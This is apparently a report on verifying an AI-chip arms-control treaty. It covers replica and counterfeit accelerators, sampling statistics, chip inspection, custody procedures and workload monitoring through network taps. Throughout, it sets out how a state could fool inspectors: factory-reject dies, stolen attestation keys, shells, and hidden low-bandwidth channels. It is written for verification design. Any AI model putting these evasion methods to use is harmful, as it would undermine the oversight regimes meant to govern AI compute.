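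### What the state gains per replica

Each replica frees one H100 for secret work. To make it, the state uses wafers, memory and packaging that could have gone into ordinary accelerators for the same secret site. If those accelerators would have had the computing power of c H100s, the gain per replica is

G = 1 − c.

If a replica is as fast as an H100 and its parts could have made an equally fast accelerator, c = 1 and the state gains nothing. G includes only secret computing power, not the declared work that a weak replica can't do.

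| Replica | Speed compared with an H100 | c | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell with no advanced die or working HBM | None | About 0 | About 1 |
| H20 relabelled as an H100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Stand-in based on the Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stand-in based on the Ascend 960DT | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy cut down to the H100's die area | 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.4 to −0.7 |

The copy has the worst result, even though it comes closest to the real circuit. If only memory were scarce, the state would give up just the Ascends that could have used the copy's memory, worth about 0.6 H100s. But at the 12 percent yield, the wafer space for one good 814 mm² die could also have produced more than three pairs of Ascend 950 dies. Huawei can fit the pairs that have no HBM with slower memory and sell them as 950PRs. The state would then give up 1.7 H100s of rated performance to hide one H100. At the lower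 defect rate of 0.14, c falls to about 1, so the state would roughly break even.

The best argument for replicas nearly as fast as the original is that chips with the same rated speed can differ in usefulness. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, couldn't complete a training run and went back to NVIDIA. If a secret project needed to train models, one H100 might be worth two or three Ascends with the same total rating, and swapping could be worthwhile even at c = 1. The difference is smaller for running finished models. UDN cites a comparison by Chinese media in which the 950DT was slightly faster than NVIDIA's H200 at this work but reached only 30 to 40 percent of the speed of the newer B200.

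Diverting parts would probably hurt Chinese companies more now than it would have then. US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 restrict their use of data centres abroad, which supplied about 30 percent of their AI computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. This makes every domestic accelerator more valuable to them, so a project that took half the year's HBM would face strong opposition at home. Shells built from older silicon would use almost no parts that these companies want.

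### Replicas of China's own accelerators

NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei and the next four Chinese designers together had 47 percent, according to IDC figures that Baptista and Pan report. A Chinese register would therefore contain many chips designed in China. The state could get the masks, firmware and signing keys for these chips from its own companies, and the fab that made the originals could make more. The state would not need to reverse engineer anything, and its replicas could be ready before the first inspection.

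A perfect replica of an Ascend 950DT would be another 950DT, so the state would gain nothing by swapping it for the declared chip. It would do better to leave the extra chip off the register.

Factory rejects are a much bigger problem for inspectors. At a 35 percent yield, more than 90 of the 143 Ascend 950 dies on each wafer fail. Like failed H100s, some could still pass attestation. Huawei could package these dies with memory stacks that had also failed. The packaged chip would have the right outline under an X-ray, a valid key, and the right gate pitch in a cross-section. Even a laboratory that imaged the whole die would find the genuine layout, with a flaw somewhere among billions of transistors.

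Using these rejects in replicas gives up almost no computing power, so c is close to 0 and the state gains nearly the whole value of each genuine chip it hides. On the same assumptions, making the 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would leave nearly 5 million failed dies. Huawei may sell some of the better ones in slower products, but packaging capacity would run out long before the dies did.

Of the six checks, only the timed workload would reliably expose a reject, and inspectors would need a trustworthy reference chip for it. They can buy an H100 in many countries, but Huawei sells most of its Ascends in China, where the state could choose which chip they received. The Straits Times reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and a chip bought there would make a better reference. DeepSeek has also published the code it uses to run its models on the 950DT, along with figures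 for the chip's speed, which inspectors could compare with a suspect module's. Inspectors checking American accelerators would also have to look for rejects, because NVIDIA has them too.

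## Inspecting for replicas, including cheaper fakes

A state doesn't need a fab to make a fake accelerator. Criminals already sell fake NVIDIA graphics cards built from older chips, and US prosecutors say that smugglers got dummy servers past a government audit.

### What counterfeiters already do

The case most like a treaty inspection involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around NVIDIA's accelerators. In March 2026 US authorities unsealed an indictment of three people, including a company co-founder, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to ship servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants put thousands of dummy servers in warehouses after the real ones had gone to China, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and an accomplice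 loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies.

The dummies allegedly passed an inspection by Supermicro's own compliance staff and later an audit by the US Department of Commerce. TechRadar notes that the indictment doesn't explain how the inspectors checked the servers. The dummies had never been plugged in, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, and trying to start one would have exposed it, so the inspectors probably relied on labels and a count.

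Counterfeiters of graphics cards put more work into each fake. They often imitate the RTX 4090, an expensive consumer card, using a processor from the previous generation. The two processors have compatible pins and nearly the same area, 628 square millimetres for the old one and 608 for the new, according to TweakTown's *There's a new GeForce RTX 4090 scam*. The counterfeiters polish off the old markings and laser-engrave new ones.

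In April 2026, the repair shop Northwest Repair received one of these cards from a customer who had bought it used on eBay. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* reports that no test bench recognised the card. The engraving on the processor was correct for an RTX 4090, but the capacitors around it belonged to the older generation, according to heise online's *Almost perfect forgery*. Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing* points out that the buyer could have seen this only by taking off the cooler and cleaning the chip.

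TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* describes a 2025 case in which a customer paid 10,000 yuan ($1,392) for each card. ITC.ua lists signs that three of the cards were fake, including a code printed in the wrong place and a substrate that was too thin. The fourth card was genuine, and the technician repaired it by replacing two memory chips and some capacitors, according to Tom's Hardware.

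Forgers also reuse parts of genuine cards. TweakTown's *GPU scam warning* says that people in China remove processors from real RTX 4090s and sell them on custom boards, some with twice the original memory. This probably leaves many genuine boards empty. TechSpot mentions cards sold with no processor or memory, and a fake that Amazon sold in January 2024 that contained an RTX 4080 processor.

| Fake | How it came to light | Check it would pass | Check it would fail |
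|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy server with real labels | Surveillance footage, according to prosecutors | Count and serial numbers | Switching it on |
| Older processor with new engraving | Card didn't start, then capacitors looked wrong | Appearance, with the cooler on | Attestation, timed workload, X-ray compared with a genuine card |
| Card with no processor | Published reports don't say | Appearance, with the cooler on | Switching it on, X-ray |
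| Genuine processor on a new board with altered memory | Sellers often say so openly | Identity, probably speed | Comparison of the board and memory with the original |

In the 2025 case, the forger could profit only if each fake cost less than 10,000 yuan to make, including the old card. That is less than a twentieth of the 2025 price of a genuine H100. A state could therefore make thousands of convincing-looking shells, and inspectors who only read labels would be no better protected than the buyers on eBay.

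These fakes had to fool a customer only until the sale, so few forgers bothered to make them run. A state would expect inspectors to switch its replicas on, and it could afford to make better ones. SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026) summarises a talk by Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security, who says counterfeiters already copy packaging, serial numbers and the simpler behaviour of circuits. His company works on chip fingerprinting, which he recommends as the remedy, so he may be too pessimistic about the older methods.

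### Comparing a suspect with a genuine H100

The repair technicians could recognise the fakes because they knew what a real RTX 4090 looks like. Inspectors have the same advantage with the H100, because they can buy genuine ones without the inspected state's help. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing an accelerator with known devices to check its claimed performance approximately, or scanning the chip to check it precisely.

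Inspectors should buy more than one H100 for reference. Genuine modules differ in memory, in speed and perhaps in what fills the sixth memory position, so a module that differs from a single reference might still be genuine. Fifty from different production batches would cost about $1.55 million at the 2025 price of $31,000 each. Inspectors should test these modules before using them as references, since some sellers of used H100s may be counterfeiters. American inspectors could ask NVIDIA to confirm where each module came from. Chinese inspectors preparing for visits to American data centres might prefer to buy theirs quietly, from several countries, before the agreement takes effect.

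Nuclear inspectors can't buy a genuine warhead for comparison, and a state won't let foreigners examine its own closely enough to learn the design. Arms-control researchers have therefore built machines that measure a warhead but hide the measurements. Cankaya describes one called CIVET, which analyses radiation readings with software that both sides developed and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. The machine can compare an object with a reference warhead, but the reference has to come from the state under inspection. If the state supplies a dummy as the reference, every matching dummy will pass. One proposal is to take the reference from a missile on active duty, because a state is unlikely to put dummies on missiles it relies on for defence.

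Inspectors can get genuine samples of the inspected state's own accelerators more easily than warheads, but less easily than H100s. If they can't find Huawei's Ascends on sale abroad, they could borrow an idea from nuclear arms control and take reference chips from machines that the state visibly depends on, such as those running a large public chatbot.

### How many chips to test

Suppose a share f of the declared chips are replicas, and a test catches a replica with probability s. Inspectors who pick one chip at random catch a replica with probability f × s, so they miss with probability 1 − f × s. If they test n chips, the chance of catching at least one replica is

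P = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n.

Cankaya uses the same formula without s, which assumes the test catches every replica. If 1 percent of chips are replicas, 300 tests then give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If 0.1 percent are replicas, inspectors need about 3,000 tests for the same chance. With s included, the number needed is roughly 3 ÷ (f × s), so a test that catches only half the replicas doubles it. With f at 1 percent, inspectors would then need about 600 tests, and 300 would give only a 78 percent chance.

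The size of the register affects the number of chips inspectors have to test only through f, the share of registered chips that are replicas. If a state hides 1,000 H100s behind replicas, f is 1 percent for a register of 100,000 chips and 0.1 percent for a register of a million, so inspectors have to test ten times as many chips from the larger register.

The formula slightly understates the odds of finding a replica when inspectors test a large share of the chips. They don't test the same chip twice, so each genuine chip they rule out raises the chance that the next one is a replica. For 10 replicas among 10,000 chips, they would need about 2,600 tests instead of the 3,000 the formula gives.

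A bigger problem is that a state could put all its replicas at one site. If inspectors visit 10 of its 50 sites, they have a 20 percent chance of visiting that one, however many chips they test at each. They should therefore sample chips from the whole register and visit every site. This seems feasible. Baker reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. He cites estimates from around that time of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and not all of them hold advanced chips.

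A state will design its replicas to pass the tests it expects, so a replica doesn't have an independent chance s of being caught each time it is tested. If every replica carries a valid stolen key, for example, then s is zero for attestation, and attesting 100,000 chips will reveal at most duplicate keys. Inspectors gain more by adding a different kind of test than by repeating one that the state has prepared for.

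A treaty may not need a 95 percent chance of detection. Cankaya, drawing on the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, reasons that a state that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it would gain. If 1 percent of the chips are replicas and the test is perfect, 69 tests give an even chance of detection. Five such rounds, each with a fresh sample, would raise that to 97 percent if the replicas stayed in place throughout.

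### What it costs to open chips

Opening a package usually destroys the chip, so the cost of inspection rises with the sample size. The table uses the 2025 price, which may have changed since, but only a very large change would affect the choice between these samples.

| Chips opened | Replacement cost | Chance of catching a replica if 1% are replicas | Replica share that gives a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
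| 30 | $0.93 million | 26% | 9.5% |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 63% | 3% |
| 300 | $9.3 million | 95% | 1% |
| 3,000 | $93 million | Almost certain | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every replica it opens, and they leave out its fees.

Inspectors could offer a genuine H100 for each chip they destroy, so an honest operator would lose nothing. If the operator refused to install hardware from a rival government, the inspectors could pay cash instead.

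Inspectors can open broken chips without destroying working ones. Accelerators fail in ordinary use, and under the draft treaty described earlier, inspectors have to certify the destruction of every broken one. If 3 percent of the chips at a 10,000-chip site failed in a year, inspectors would have 300 to choose from. Opening a random sample before the chips are shredded would catch a state that was shredding replicas and keeping the originals. It would provide much less evidence about the chips still in the racks, because the state decides which chips to report as broken.

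### Cheap tests on many chips, expensive tests on a few

A reasonable inspection of 100,000 H100s at 20 sites would have three stages.

| Stage | Chips | What inspectors do | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 100,000 | Count them, read serial numbers, run attestation, look for duplicate keys | Missing chips, dead shells, uncertified or reused keys |
| 2 | 300 at random | Disconnect each module, run a timed challenge on their own server, weigh it and X-ray it | Shells with stolen keys, relabelled chips, slow stand-ins |
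| 3 | 30 of those 300 at random | Open the package, check the die and cut a cross-section | Copies made on a different process |

Stage 2 averages 15 modules per site. If a module takes an hour to remove, test and return, a team with two test stations could finish a site in a working day. Twenty teams should arrive on the same day, so the state can't drive genuine H100s from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors.

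Opening 30 chips gives only a 26 percent chance of catching a state that has replaced 1 percent of its H100s with copies good enough to pass stage 2. That is tolerable because the state gains much more from weak replicas, and stage 2 has a 95 percent chance of catching those at the same 1 percent share. If the state replaced 10 percent of its chips with good copies, opening 30 would catch it 96 percent of the time.

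The inspectors should choose the 30 only after stage 2 finishes, so the operator can't give special treatment to the modules that will go to the laboratory. They should also open suspicious modules, but never instead of the random ones, since a good replica won't look suspicious.

A cross-section would usually show whether SMIC or TSMC made the die. Imaging a whole die takes far longer, and inspectors would need to do it only if they suspected that a chip was made with the right process but had the wrong circuit. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the imaging by stripping a different layer from each of several chips, scanning several samples at once and using many electron beams. This requires more equipment and more chips.

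Between the rack and the laboratory, someone could replace a replica with a genuine H100, so custody matters as much as the test itself.

1. The inspectors arrive at short notice and put a person or a camera at every exit. From then on, no accelerator leaves the building.
2. They draw the rack positions with their own random numbers, one batch at a time, and go straight to each rack with the operator.
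3. The operator switches the module off, which clears its memory, and removes it while the inspectors watch.
4. The inspectors photograph, weigh and X-ray the module. They also record a timing fingerprint, which identifies a chip by small manufacturing differences.
5. Both sides seal the box, and people from both sides travel with it.
6. The laboratory repeats the measurements before opening anything. The tiny bubbles in the solder should appear in the same places on both X-rays.
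7. Both sides keep part of the remains, so that a second laboratory can check the result.

Fingerprints work better here than over a chip's lifetime, because the inspectors only have to recognise a module they measured a few days earlier. They still need evidence that a fingerprint will match after transport. Cambou recommends measuring several times, because a real device's readings vary slightly and a recording might not reproduce that variation.

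### Swaps, repairs, false alarms and refusals

A state could try to swap a chip as soon as it learns which ones the inspectors want, so inspections should leave it no time to do so. Baker notes that some states have agreed to admit IAEA inspectors with two hours' notice, where an older type of agreement allowed 24. He also suggests requiring each chip to stay at a site for a minimum period after it arrives, because otherwise an operator could claim that any chip it didn't want tested had just been shipped elsewhere. If a selected module disappears or is damaged, supposedly by accident, on the way to the test bench, inspectors should count it as a failure.

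Repairs are harder to judge because an honest operator may have replaced a voltage regulator, moved a processor to a new board or bought a refurbished module, and any of these can look like tampering. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, warns that decommissioning and replacement are weak points too, because someone could in theory extract a retired chip's identifiers and use them to disguise another chip. A repair log would help if operators filed each entry when the repair happened and kept the removed parts for inspectors. An entry filed only after the chip has been selected for inspection is very weak evidence that the repair was legitimate.

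The operator may also not know that its chips are fake. Chinese companies have bought many restricted NVIDIA chips through brokers, who could easily have sold them some fakes. A state that registered these in good faith would look the same to inspectors as one that was cheating. It could reduce this risk by testing its chips during the first 120 days and withdrawing any that failed, and the agreement should let it do so without penalty. The inspectors could then ask who sold the failed chips and check whether the genuine ones are anywhere in the state.

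The sampling formula also gives the chance that an honest state triggers a false alarm. If a timed test wrongly fails 1 percent of genuine chips, then 300 tests will produce at least one false alarm 95 percent of the time. At the same error rate, attesting 100,000 genuine chips would raise about 1,000 false alarms. A single failed test therefore can't count as a violation. Inspectors should retest the module on a different server, then compare it with several reference H100s, and open it if doubt remains. Retesting removes errors caused by a bad cable or an old driver. A genuine chip that is always slow will fail again, but a laboratory can confirm that it is genuine.

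Cankaya warns that a state has less to fear from inspections if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each of which reveals more information, until the evidence points clearly to a mistake or a deliberate violation. He does not say what those steps should be.

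Confirming that a module is a replica doesn't prove that the government put it there. An employee could make good money by stealing H100s, at $31,000 a module, and leaving dummies behind. Baker proposes security rules along the whole supply chain that would make quiet thefts harder, so that a violation could be traced to a particular facility and its owner. A single replica in a rack may be the result of theft, but several dozen with the same engraving, spread over four sites, would be hard to blame on a thief.

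A state could also refuse to let inspectors open its chips. It would have little excuse to refuse for an H100, since NVIDIA owns the design and inspectors can already take apart as many H100s as they like. Refusing is more reasonable for an Ascend, because a foreign laboratory would learn how Huawei's latest chip works. To avoid this, the parties could use a jointly run laboratory that reports only whether the chip matched a reference.

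Letting the state veto a few selections would be a poor compromise. If a tenth of the chips were replicas and the inspectors chose 30, a state with three vetoes could avoid having any replica inspected 65 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if it had no vetoes. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define non-cooperation as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume it indicates a more serious one.

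### Checking the work instead of the chips

Cankaya's design avoids much of this, because it doesn't depend on any accelerator being genuine. Inspectors watch what goes into and out of a group of accelerators and check that the declared work explains it. The draft describes a process along these lines:

1. Operators divide the data centre into closed units, which can be as small as a few hundred accelerators. Everything a unit exchanges with the outside passes through a monitored link.
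2. As with the gateway described earlier, a simple device on the link, called a network tap, sends the inspectors only hashes of the traffic. The operator keeps the original data, together with a list of which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data, and whatever else is needed to repeat the job, into a sealed room of computers inside the data centre.
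4. The room contains at least three separate systems. The state trusts one, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts the last. Each repeats the calculation and compares its result with the recorded traffic.
5. If the three agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both sides can see exactly what it contains.

Optical splitters and one-way links control where the information goes. They contain no computing parts, so both sides can inspect them. The guards, cameras and sensors are there to stop anyone from bypassing the taps.

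The sampling formula applies to jobs as well as chips, so if 300 randomly chosen jobs all check out, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the jobs were false. Nobody has built the whole system yet, but Cankaya hopes to build it from existing components for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The system would suit data centres that answer users' prompts better than those that train models, because training would need either much larger units or taps that can handle far more data.

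Untrusted accelerators can help with the checking. A small trusted device sends an ordinary accelerator the inputs of a job but not the result that the operator claimed. Even a replica could match that result only by doing the calculation.

A replica in the declared racks could contain more computing power than the chip it imitates and use the excess for secret work. The results would still have to leave through a hidden channel. Cankaya thinks that keeping such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 100 GB model would take about 25 years. The same channel could carry nearly two million words of text a day, so secretly using a finished model would be harder to stop than stealing one or secretly training one.

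A shell instead serves to free a genuine H100 for use at a hidden site that has no taps. Taps in the declared data centre could reveal only that it did less work than its chips should allow, and data centres are rarely busy all the time. If 10,000 chips would normally run at 70 percent of capacity, 9,000 could do the same work at 78 percent. Cankaya proposes resource accounting, which compares a unit's output with what its declared hardware could produce, but an operator can always say that some of the chips were idle.

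Inspectors could remove that excuse by making a closed unit run at full load. If a tenth of the accelerators in a 256-accelerator unit were shells, it would finish about 10 percent less work than a genuine one, and the inspectors would probably notice. If only two or three were shells, the shortfall would be around 1 percent, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

Memory challenges have a similar limit. Inspectors fill every chip's memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. Cankaya estimates that filling a whole unit takes tens of minutes. Three missing H100s leave a gap of 240 GB, which the operator could cover with undeclared memory in the servers. He says nobody has yet shown that timing can distinguish data in one server's memory from data in another's.

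So a state that replaced 1 percent of its accelerators with shells might get past the taps, the accounting and the memory challenges. Inspectors would still have to disconnect some modules and test them one at a time, as in stage 2. Finding the hidden site would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which Baker and colleagues group together as methods centred on people. These depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. Replacing 1,000 modules would involve at least the technicians who unplug them, the people who make the shells and the staff of the secret data centre.
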